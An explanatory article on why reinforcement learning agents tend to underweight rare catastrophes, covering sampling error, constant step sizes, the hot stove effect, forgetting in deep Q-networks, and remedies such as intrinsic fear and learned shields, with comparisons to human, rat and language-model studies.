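# How the rarity of catastrophes in training shapes the weight reinforcement learners put on harm

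## How a reinforcement learner acquires a weight on harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the designer of the training task assigns to events, such as a point for a won game or a deduction for a crash. Unless someone builds caution in another way, the agent learns it from the rewards that followed its own past actions. This works well enough for harms that happen often. It is harder for catastrophes, meaning outcomes whose harm is irreparable or far larger than ordinary reward could offset, because training usually contains few or none. The weight the agent ends up putting on a catastrophe depends on how often one occurs in training.

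### Rewards, returns and episodes

The usual formal model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

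The agent's target is the return, the total reward of an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count more. The choice of γ therefore affects how much weight delayed harm gets. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 50,000 reduces the return by about 18,500 if it comes as the hundredth reward, but by only about 2 if it comes as the thousandth.

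An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. When the pole falls too far, the episode ends and the pole is returned to vertical, which is called a reset. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The state that ends an episode is called a terminal state. Its value is zero by convention, which matters a lot when a disaster ends the episode.

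A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Because most tasks involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns from run to run. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats the return as a random variable and ranks policies by its expected value, the average over all possible runs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, also define the objective as finding the policy with the highest expected return. An agent with this objective is risk-neutral, so it values a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000 equally.

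### What the agent stores

A value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of the return that follows a state or an action. Learners get this estimate in different ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides reinforcement learning methods into model-based ones, which learn the task's transition probabilities and rewards, and model-free ones, which look for a good policy without learning either.

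The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a number Q(S, A) for each action A in each state S, an estimate of the return after that action if the agent chooses as well as it can from then on. After every step it revises the number for the action it has just taken:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

The learner forms a new estimate of the action's value by adding the reward R to the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state S′. It then moves its old estimate toward the new one by a fraction α of the difference between them. This fraction is called the step size, so a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way.

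Suppose an action ends the episode immediately, so that no later state contributes to its estimate, and has always given a reward of 1. With the estimate at 1, the term in brackets is zero, and further rewards of 1 leave the estimate unchanged. If a disaster then produces a reward of −49,999, the term in brackets is −50,000, and at α = 0.1 the estimate drops from 1 to −4,999 in a single step. Here, the harm can affect the estimate only through R. In a longer task it could also arrive through the estimate for the next state, but that estimate must itself have been changed by an earlier R. If the disaster never occurs during a run, the estimate stays at 1, whatever penalty the designer has written into the reward function.

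Q-learning's estimates have been proven to approach the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and Barto point out that any method with a general guarantee of finding the best behaviour needs the same condition. When some actions are catastrophic, the guarantee therefore covers only an agent that keeps causing catastrophes.

A reinforcement learner easily learns how much weight to put on a harm that happens often in training. In the cliff-walking task from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The direct route runs along the edge of a cliff, and stepping off gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agents explored by picking a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the route along the edge and occasionally fell off because of these random moves. Sarsa,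 a related algorithm that accounts for its random moves in its estimates, learned a longer route away from the edge and did better during training. Both algorithms had many chances to learn how bad a fall is, because random moves near the edge repeatedly led over it.

A model-based learner instead learns where each action leads and what reward each outcome gives, and it computes an action's value when it needs one. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with an imaginary rat in a maze with four goal boxes worth 4, 0, 2 and 3. The rat has learned to run to the box worth 4. Someone then puts it directly into that box, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 1. A model-based rat heads for the box worth 3 on its next run. A model-free rat still relies on its stored values, and it has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before they reflect the change.

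They also describe an experiment with real rats that relates to learned caution. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever was returned, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing it had never made them ill. They seemed to combine two pieces of knowledge, that pressing the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. In a follow-up, Adams (1982) found the same effect in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Psychologists usually interpret this as long practice turning a deliberate action into a habit, though some disagree.

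A model-based agent is still not safe by itself. Sutton and Barto note that a learned model can be wrong because the environment is random and the agent has seen only a limited number of samples. A model learned only from uneventful trials won't include a catastrophe either. Its advantage is that it represents the probability of an outcome separately from its harm, so a person who knows these figures can enter them.

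Policy-gradient methods, another model-free family, need no value estimates to choose an action. The policy is a function, often a neural network, whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action, and learning changes these parameters directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update for each action is θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(A|S, θ). The last factor is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of repeating action A in state S, and the return G scales the step in that direction. A high return makes the action more likely, and a strongly negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over all possible episodes, these steps point towards a higher expected return. But a training run samples only some of those episodes, and a catastrophe can affect the run only if it happens in one of them, where it produces a large negative G.

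### The harm weight

An agent's harm weight is how bad it treats one catastrophe as being, measured in units of ordinary reward. It can be inferred from the risks the agent accepts. Suppose an option yields g more reward than a safe alternative but adds a probability p of catastrophe. The agent's harm weight is below g/p if it takes the option and above g/p if it declines. Random exploratory moves do not count as choices, so the cliff-walker's falls, which happened by chance, are not evidence that it put a low weight on falling.

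In the example used throughout, an agent can take a safe route, which gives a reward of 0, or a shortcut, which gives a reward of 1 but causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 10,000. The true value of the catastrophe is −50,000. The expected value of the shortcut is therefore 1 − 50,000/10,000 = −4, so the agent should take the safe route. It will take the shortcut if its harm weight is below 10,000.

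An agent can make the right choice here with the wrong weight. With a harm weight of 12,000, it declines the shortcut even though it counts the catastrophe as less than a quarter as bad as it is. If the reward for the shortcut rises to 2, the threshold becomes 20,000 and the same agent takes it, at a true expected value of −3. An observer who saw both choices could place the weight between 10,000 and 20,000, and could narrow the range by testing other rewards.

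The figure of 50,000 is an assumption. An agent that accepts some risk of catastrophe for some gain implicitly puts a finite weight on the catastrophe, though some people would refuse to put any finite weight on an irreparable harm.

The weight mixes three things. One is the probability that the agent's experience or model assigns to the catastrophe. Another is the size of the loss as it appears in the returns, which can differ from the loss in the world. The last is the attitude to risk that the designer has built into the objective. As a simplification, let a single multiplier stand for that attitude, with 1 for a risk-neutral agent and more than 1 for an agent that counts rare losses extra. Then

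harm weight = risk multiplier × (estimated probability ÷ true probability) × loss in the returns

Real risk-sensitive objectives depend on the whole distribution of returns and do not reduce to one multiplier, but the formula is enough to show how the parts combine in the shortcut example.

| Agent | Estimated probability | Loss in the returns | Risk multiplier | Harm weight | Takes the shortcut? |
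|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on every count | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | No |
| Underrates the probability | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Registers a tenth of the loss | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Underrates the probability, strongly risk-averse | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 50,000 | No |
| Has no catastrophe in its experience, strongly risk-averse | 0 | 50,000 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

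The agent in the top row is risk-neutral and still stays on the safe route, because the other route's expected value is already negative when the catastrophe is included at its proper probability and severity. Risk-neutrality is therefore not the problem in this example. Extra risk aversion can make up for an underrated probability, as in the fourth row, but not for a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero.

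Two of these agents share a harm weight of 5,000 for different reasons, and an observer could not tell them apart by their choices at the shortcut. A model-free learner does not store the information needed to distinguish those reasons either. If it takes the shortcut enough times with a small enough step size, its estimate settles where upward and downward revisions balance, at 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−49,999) = −4. It stores only this value for the shortcut. With the same gain of 1, a 1-in-100 chance of losing 500 or a certain loss of 5 would have produced the same number. If an engineer later finds that the catastrophe is ten times as likely as training suggested, the true value of the shortcut becomes 1 − 50 = −49, but the agent cannot calculate this from −4 without a separate record of the loss. It has to learn the new value through more trials, and so through more catastrophes. A policy-gradient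 learner has the same limitation, except that it stores the combined effect in its action probabilities.

### A penalty set too low and a penalty never met

A trained agent may be reckless because the designer set too small a penalty for harm, or because the agent never incurred the penalty during training. These problems are easy to confuse. Raising the penalty in the reward function fixes the first, but the second can occur with a penalty of any size.

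Experiments by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, help to separate the two. They trained agents on Atari video games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as the death of the player's character on the first level of Road Runner. In one condition they relied on a penalty to teach avoidance. For Road Runner and Pong, the penalty exceeded the highest possible episode score by 15,000 points and 46 points respectively, so that no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. They could not do this for Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm there clipped every reward to +1 or −1, a common way to keep training stable. A penalty of any size therefore reached the agent as −1. In the shortcut example, clipping would give an uneventful trip a reward of +1 and a catastrophic one −1, a difference of 2. A risk-neutral agent that knew the odds perfectly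 would then have a harm weight of 2 instead of 50,000.

In that case, the penalty is too small by the time it reaches the agent, and a change to the algorithm could restore its size. The other problem would remain after that change. Saunders and colleagues argue that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one and learned from the bad result. Their penalty in Road Runner was large enough, but an agent still could not learn from it before its first death.

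Repeating the training with the same random draws and a penalty ten times larger shows whether the original penalty was too small or the agent never encountered it. If the agent encountered the penalty, its value estimates change, and a large enough multiple also changes its choices. If it never did, every update is identical because none of them used the penalty.

From here on, the designer has set the penalty to match the true harm, at 50,000. Training can still produce an agent whose choices reflect only part of that penalty, or none of it. The catastrophe may be too rare to occur during training, or the agent may learn to avoid it and then forget that it is harmful. A reset may erase the damage before it lowers the return. A human overseer may block every dangerous action, so the agent never experiences the consequences. Some exploration rules treat an untested action as good until experience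 shows otherwise, so the agent may have to cause a catastrophe to learn that an action is dangerous.

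## Why most learners underestimate a rare disaster

Averaging past rewards is an unbiased way to estimate what an action is worth. If thousands of learners each used the shortcut the same number of times, the average of their estimates would be very close to the shortcut's true value of −4. But each learner acts on its own estimate, and when a loss is rare and very large, most of those estimates are too high.

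### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Suppose many learners each use the shortcut 1,000 times, and each then values it at its own average reward. Each learner has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, chance of having no catastrophe in those 1,000 uses. The harm weights below come from the previous section's formula for a risk-neutral learner.

| Catastrophes in 1,000 uses | Share of learners | Value estimate | Harm weight |
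|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | −49 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0.45% | −99 | 1,000,000 |

Across all learners, including the roughly 1 in 6,500 that sees three or more disasters, the estimates average −4 and the harm weights average 50,000, which are the correct values. But no single learner is near either figure. About nine in ten have estimates that are too high by 5, so they take the shortcut, while the rest have estimates that are too low by 45 or more.

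More experience corrects this, but slowly. Half the learners have seen a catastrophe after about 6,900 uses, and 37% still have not after 10,000. After 30,000 uses, only 5% still value the shortcut above zero, but by then the average learner has caused three catastrophes.

The same thing happens in longer tasks. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that earns more reward at higher speed but very occasionally skids on a slippery road. They simulated 10,000 runs of 50 steps, with a fixed chance of a penalty at each step. At a 5% chance per step, about 92% of such runs contain at least one penalty. At 0.5%, only about 22% do, and most runs have the same penalty-free return.

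Somavaji NS and colleagues mainly studied risk-averse learners, which estimate the whole distribution of returns and give extra weight to its worst part. These learners have to estimate the worst part from the same few samples, so their caution is unreliable where data are scarce. The researchers propose fitting a standard curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small outcomes, to the worst part of the distribution and extrapolating from it. This can help a learner that has seen some bad outcomes of various sizes, but not one whose 1,000 trips all returned exactly 1, because its data contain no bad outcomes to extrapolate from.

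### What a clean record can rule out

A learner that has gone 1,000 uses without a catastrophe cannot conclude that the probability of one is zero. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the highest probability still reasonably compatible with that record.

If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

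After 1,000 uneventful uses, the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true probability. At that rate the shortcut would be worth 1 − 150 = −149. The record is therefore consistent with any value from −149 to +1, and the learner's estimate is +1, the most favourable of these.

The rule also gives the number of uneventful uses needed to justify taking the shortcut. The shortcut breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 1 in 50,000, and it takes 150,000 uneventful uses to bring the bound down to that level. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, that many uses would cause about 15 catastrophes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 3 million. So an agent that insisted on this standard would almost never approve a shortcut this dangerous.

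But the calculation needs the number of uses and the size of a loss that has not yet happened. An agent that stores only a value estimate has neither. The bound also assumes that the probability stays the same, so a clean record on dry roads doesn't bound the risk on icy ones.

### How a constant step size discards old disasters

So far each learner has given all its past rewards equal weight. Q-learning does this only if its step size shrinks as experience accumulates. With a constant step size α, the newest reward gets a weight of α, and each later update multiplies the weight of every older reward by 1 − α. This makes sense when the environment may change, because old rewards may no longer be relevant. But it also means that a single disaster eventually has almost no effect on the learner's estimate.

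At a step size of 0.01, one catastrophe lowers an estimate of 1 by 500, to −499. Each harmless use then closes one hundredth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 1, so the estimate is positive again after about 620 harmless uses. The chance of another catastrophe during those uses is only about 6%.

If the learner kept using the shortcut regardless, its estimate would be above zero about 94% of the time, and longer training would not change that. To keep the estimate typically within 1 of the true value, the step size would need to be about 0.000008. The learner would then effectively average over its last 125,000 uses, which contain about a dozen catastrophes.

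All of this happens to a single stored number. The next section covers another way that neural networks can lose what they have learned.

### The hot stove effect

The estimate needs 620 more uses of the shortcut to recover from −499, but a learner that always picks the route with the higher estimate compares −499 with 0 and stays on the safe route. Its estimate is now far too low, and it no longer collects the evidence that would correct it. A learner whose estimate is too high keeps using the shortcut and eventually gets that evidence. Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001 as the hot stove effect.

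*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even when learners keep sampling after bad results. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. Ten new payoffs shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new payoff shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Denrell proves that the mean of the final averages is too low for any payoff distribution, as long as better early results lead to more sampling, and that the same holds for learners that weight recent payoffs more heavily.

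However, his proof that most learners' estimates end up too low assumes symmetric payoffs. The shortcut's payoffs are extremely lopsided, so the average estimate can be too low while most learners' estimates are too high. Suppose all learners use the shortcut 1,000 times, after which those with a positive average use it another 10,000 times and the others quit. The average estimate across learners falls to about −8, twice as bad as the true value of about −4, because those who quit are stuck at −49 or lower. Yet a third of all learners have seen no catastrophe and value the shortcut at +1. Another third have seen one in 11,000 uses and value it at about −3.5. So two thirds of the learners rate the shortcut too highly.

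Other researchers have found that simple learners can become risk-averse without being designed to. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Foraging Bees*, Niv, Joel and colleagues used simulated evolution to find near-optimal learning rules for artificial bumblebees collecting nectar. The bees avoided risk, as real bees do, and Niv and colleagues attribute this directly to the learning rule. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved a similar result for ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far but chooses at random with a small probability ε. If ε declines slowly towards zero, the algorithm ends up almost always choosing a certain 0 over a coin flip between +1 and −1. In their simulations, the preference persisted for a long time even when the risky option was slightly better.

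They also tried two corrections. When they divided each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm had chosen that action, the algorithm became risk-neutral between two options. When they divided by the probability itself, which is the idea behind importance sampling (covered in a later section), the estimates became unbiased but the choices again did not, and the algorithm became risk-seeking.

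This acquired risk aversion offers little protection against catastrophes. Haupt and Narayanan's learners avoid options whose rewards have varied. A coin flip's rewards vary from the start, but the shortcut gives a reward of exactly 1 every time until the first catastrophe, so until then it looks like the safest option.

Foragers face the opposite problem when the good outcome is the rare one. In *Evolution of social learning*, Arbilly, Motro and colleagues (2011) considered environments where the best food patches carry a high risk of failure. Animals that learn only from their own visits tend to avoid these patches, because most visits are disappointing. Small samples and the hot stove effect both lead to too much caution here, whereas they have opposite effects when the rare outcome is a disaster.

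Which of them wins then depends mostly on the length of training and the amount of exploration. Consider an ε-greedy learner with a step size of 0.01 that chooses randomly between the two routes a tenth of the time. While its estimate is positive, it takes the shortcut on 95% of its decisions, so it makes about 10,500 decisions before its first catastrophe. A training run of a few thousand decisions therefore usually ends in underestimation. After the catastrophe, the learner takes the shortcut only on random moves, 5% of the time, and needs about 12,400 decisions to accumulate 620 harmless uses, after which it prefers the shortcut again. Over a very long run, it prefers the shortcut a little under half the time. If it explored a tenth as often, the recovery would take ten times as long and it would prefer the shortcut less than a tenth of the time. If it never explored, it would never take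 the shortcut again after one catastrophe.

### People who learn from experience

Psychologists who study the same problem in people call it "decisions from experience". Participants choose between options without knowing the odds and learn about the options from the outcomes. People who learn this way choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warrants, a robust finding that Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, trace to Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004). Prospect theory, a standard account of choices between gambles described in words, predicts that people give rare events too much weight. This difference is called the description–experience gap.

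Sampling error could explain why people seem to neglect rare events. Someone who has seen only a few outcomes may never have seen the rare one, and may be judging an unrepresentative sample quite accurately. In that case, people would be in the same position as the 90.5% of learners that value the shortcut at +1, and we would not need to assume that they neglect rare events they have seen.

Horowitz and Plonsky's own experiment can be used to check this. They had 110 people each make 100 choices in one of four tasks. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid +1 with probability 90% and −10 with probability 10%, an average of −0.1. After every choice, participants saw what both options had paid. This rules out the hot stove effect, since people who avoided B still saw its payoffs. Participants were also almost certain to see the rare loss, because the chance of 100 rounds without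 one is about 1 in 38,000.

People still chose B 71% of the time. Sampling error explains part of this. B's running average is often positive by luck, so someone who always chose the option with the better average so far would pick B about half the time. The rest may be because people rely on only a few of the outcomes they have seen. Three randomly chosen outcomes of B include no loss 73% of the time, which is close to the observed rate, although other explanations could produce a similar figure.

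Horowitz and Plonsky favour the idea that people look for patterns in the sequence of outcomes. Participants were least sensitive to a loss three rounds after it happened, then became more sensitive again, as if another loss were due. If their memory of the loss had simply faded, their sensitivity would not have risen again.

In another task, the rare event was a gain. Option B gave −1 point 90% of the time and +10 points 10% of the time, an average of +0.1, but people chose it only 28% of the time. Neglecting rare events therefore looks reckless when the rare event is a loss and cautious when it is a gain. But the stakes in these tasks were small, since choosing the wrong option lowered the score by a tenth of a point on average. An event with a 10% probability is also a thousand times more common than the catastrophe in the shortcut example.

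### Rats that avoided a rare punishment

A study of rats suggests the opposite. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024) let 20 rats choose among four holes to poke, each of which led to either sugar pellets or a time-out without food. Two of the holes usually gave shorter time-outs, of 3, 9 or 36 seconds, but rarely gave one of 240 seconds. At the other two, ordinary time-outs were somewhat longer and never exceeded 15 seconds. The extreme events made up less than 0.5% of outcomes.

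Over 41 sessions, 13 of the rats mostly alternated between the two holes that never led to the 240-second time-out. Five others kept using one of the dangerous holes regularly. After a time-out, most rats shifted a little further towards safety over their next ten pokes, while a rare jackpot of 80 pellets made almost no difference.

Degoulet and colleagues then fitted learning models to each rat's choices. Ordinary Q-learning fitted poorly for almost all of them. For 11 of the 13 avoiders, the best model excluded the extreme time-out from the running average and instead subtracted a fixed amount from the value of any hole that could produce it. This deduction would not fade over hundreds of harmless uses, as a value estimate does. If animals do learn this way, they would avoid the recency problem.

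There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Avoiding the dangerous holes added little to the rats' ordinary time-outs, which, given the published frequencies, averaged about 9.3 seconds at the safe holes and 8.7 at the dangerous ones. Training also exposed every rat to both extreme events at least four times before testing, so the study provides little evidence about learners that have never experienced the disaster. The researchers had also placed the two safe options at each rat's two favourite holes. They argue that location can't be the main explanation because most rats used more than one hole, but a rat that simply preferred those two holes would also have alternated between them. The journal assessed the evidence for a specific sensitivity to rare, extreme events as "incomplete".

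### Language models on the same tasks

Researchers can give a language model these tasks without further training by putting the record of past outcomes in its prompt. This tests how a trained model uses that evidence, not how reinforcement learning would change the model.

Horowitz and Plonsky gave their four tasks to two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 40 simulated participants for each model and prompt format. When the rare event was a loss of 10, the models chose the losing option between 74% and 90% of the time, usually more often than people did. The reason seems to be that they gave extreme weight to the latest outcome. They usually switched away right after a loss, but most of that reaction had gone by the next round. Across all four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a rule based only on the previous round, compared with 67% for people. This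 was true even when every prompt contained the complete history, from which a model could have calculated the averages. In Q-learning terms, they behaved roughly as if the step size were close to 1.

Later results are more varied. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested two GPT models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks that pay rewards and sometimes impose penalties. The models scored near the optimum, but their choices depended more than people's did on how often a deck imposed a penalty, which is worrying if the worst penalty is also the rarest. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) ran 30 trials in which language-model agents delegated work to one of two peers over 50 rounds. The agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and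 kept to it, sometimes when it was the worse one. The study did not test rare losses, but an agent that commits after a few rounds will almost never have seen one by then.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that newer models can weigh rare outcomes properly. Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between gambles, using either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Frontier reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much as a maximiser of expected payoff would, and in most cases their choices changed only moderately when they worked from a list. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed a great deal, and smaller open reasoning models did noticeably worse on lists than on stated odds. Ge and colleagues also fitted a parameter for how each model treated small probabilities, where 1 means no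 distortion and higher values mean too little weight. For the three frontier reasoning models working from lists, it was between 0.99 and 1.00, though they warn against treating the fitted values as precise.

These models read a finished list instead of choosing repeatedly, so the test leaves out the hot stove effect and the early commitment seen in the delegation task. It can't remove sampling error, because a list of 100 past uses of the shortcut would contain no catastrophe 99% of the time, and a model that perfectly averaged a list without one would value the shortcut at +1.

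## Forgetting dangers the agent has learned to avoid

A learner can experience a catastrophe often enough to estimate its value correctly, start avoiding it, and later lose that estimate. This happens because an agent that avoids a danger stops producing the examples it learned from.

### How avoidance removes its own evidence

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) describes this process as a cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which do Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of values. A DQN keeps its recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Early in training the buffer contains many catastrophes, and the network learns low values for the actions that lead to them. The agent then follows a safe policy, and its uneventful steps replace the older ones until the buffer contains no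 catastrophes. Training then stops correcting the value estimates for dangerous states, and they drift as the network adjusts to other data. If they drift high enough, the agent returns to the danger, causes another catastrophe and learns to avoid it again.

A larger penalty does not stop the cycle, because a penalty no longer affects the updates once it has left the buffer. Lipton and colleagues argue that keeping all past data would not be enough either. Ten catastrophes in the first 100,000 steps are 1 in 10,000 of the data, but after ten million safe steps they are only about 1 in 1,000,000.

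A neural network can forget what it learned from certain examples after those examples drop out of its training data. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets, not to catastrophes in the world.

Q-learning with a table changes only the entry for the action just taken, so an avoided action keeps its value indefinitely. Even the fading described in the previous section, caused by a constant step size, happened only when the agent kept taking the shortcut without harm. A network, however, computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so training on one action can change the estimate for another.

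A model with two parameters, w and u, can show how this forgetting happens. Suppose it estimates the safe route's value as w and the shortcut's as 2w + u. After learning, w = 0 and u = −4, which gives the correct values of 0 and −4. The agent now takes only the safe route, and the reward there rises to 5. Training moves w to 5 but doesn't change u, because u has no effect on the safe route's estimate. The shortcut's estimate becomes 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, so the agent goes back to the shortcut, although nothing about it has changed. If the agent stored each route's value separately in a table, the shortcut's value would still be −4.

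### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the current height. If the player goes past either edge, it falls and the episode ends. The fall has no penalty of its own, so the player loses only the reward it would have earned later.

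A good policy moves right when the agent is below some height and left when it is above it. Always moving right from the middle of the hill earns about 37 points over some 50 turns and ends in a fall. Hovering at a height of 0.9 earns that much every 42 turns for as long as the episode lasts. The DQN quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward. Moving right is better over most of the hill, and without recent falls in the data the network can easily extend that pattern to the edge.

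They found something similar in Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task from the first section. An episode can fail in four ways, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the track. A perfect policy would never fail, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn.

Random exploratory moves or general instability in training could also produce a constant rate, so the rate alone does not prove forgetting. Saunders and colleagues tested these explanations in Pong, in an experiment described in the section on human intervention.

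### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, stores examples of danger separately and trains a second network on them. The agent must be able to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but it needs no advance knowledge of what leads there. The method adds four steps to an ordinary DQN:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is called the fear radius.
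2. States further from any catastrophe go into a safe buffer.
3. A second network, the fear model F, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer. It learns to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within the fear radius.
4. The DQN trains towards a lower target whenever the next state s′ looks dangerous:

y = r + maxₐ Q(s′, a) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the deduction, and the program raises it gradually from zero. Catastrophes are few, so the danger buffer can keep every example. Half of each training batch for the fear model is therefore danger states, no matter how long the agent has been safe.

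In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a larger radius. With a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing agents, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, its predictions were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent an earlier and more gradual signal. With a radius of 20, the method far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

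Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states prevents forgetting, but it also inflates the predicted risk. Suppose an agent has used the shortcut and the safe route equally often, and the fear model's input shows which route the agent is on. The danger buffer then contains only shortcut states, while half the safe buffer does. In a balanced batch, half the examples are dangerous shortcut states and a quarter are safe ones, so the model learns to predict a 2/3 probability of danger on the shortcut, when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. To deduct the correct expected cost of 5, the designer would need λ = 7.5. Setting λ to the real harm of 50,000 would deduct about 33,000 per trip. If the agent then stopped using the shortcut, safe-route states would fill the safe buffer and the predicted danger of the shortcut would rise towards 1.

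Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose by using the method. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. The fear term then lowers that policy's average reward per step by at most λε. The policy that is best with the fear term included must earn at least this reduced reward, and its ordinary reward is at least as high as its reduced one because the fear term only subtracts. The agent therefore loses at most λε per step. At λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.04. With the same λ and ε = 0.025, the limit is 1, which is the maximum possible reward, so the proof guarantees nothing. The proof also does not limit how many catastrophes the agent causes.

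Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, treating every lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three. In Asteroids, the agent also died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. This is evidence of faster learning more than of better memory. In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, the reward rose but the death rate stayed about the same.

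Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for a higher score. This is plausible because, with λ = 0.5 and a radius of 5, even an accurate fear model would deduct only about 3 in total on the way to a death. A few extra units of reward could outweigh that penalty, even if the agent remembered the danger.

They also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. They inferred that the agent has to learn about a zone of danger around the catastrophe. They give no figures for the comparison, but the inference fits the way Q-learning works. Replaying the last step before a fall lowers the estimate for that step. The estimates for earlier steps drop only if the agent also trains on those steps, which may have left the replay buffer.

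Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, found a related problem in a simulated pinball task. When a learner trained on isolated steps, its estimates for the states those steps led to became badly wrong, because no stored step began in those states to correct the estimates. The estimates stayed accurate when each stored record began where the previous one ended. The study did not involve catastrophes, but it suggests that stored records of disasters should include the whole sequence of steps that led to each one.

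### A permanent table of mistakes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes another design that stores information about dangerous actions separately from the policy. Its algorithm, ShieldPPO, adds a table to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. When an action causes a catastrophe, the program records the action and the state the agent took it in. From then on, it sets the probability of that action in that state to zero, so the agent cannot repeat the mistake however much the policy network changes.

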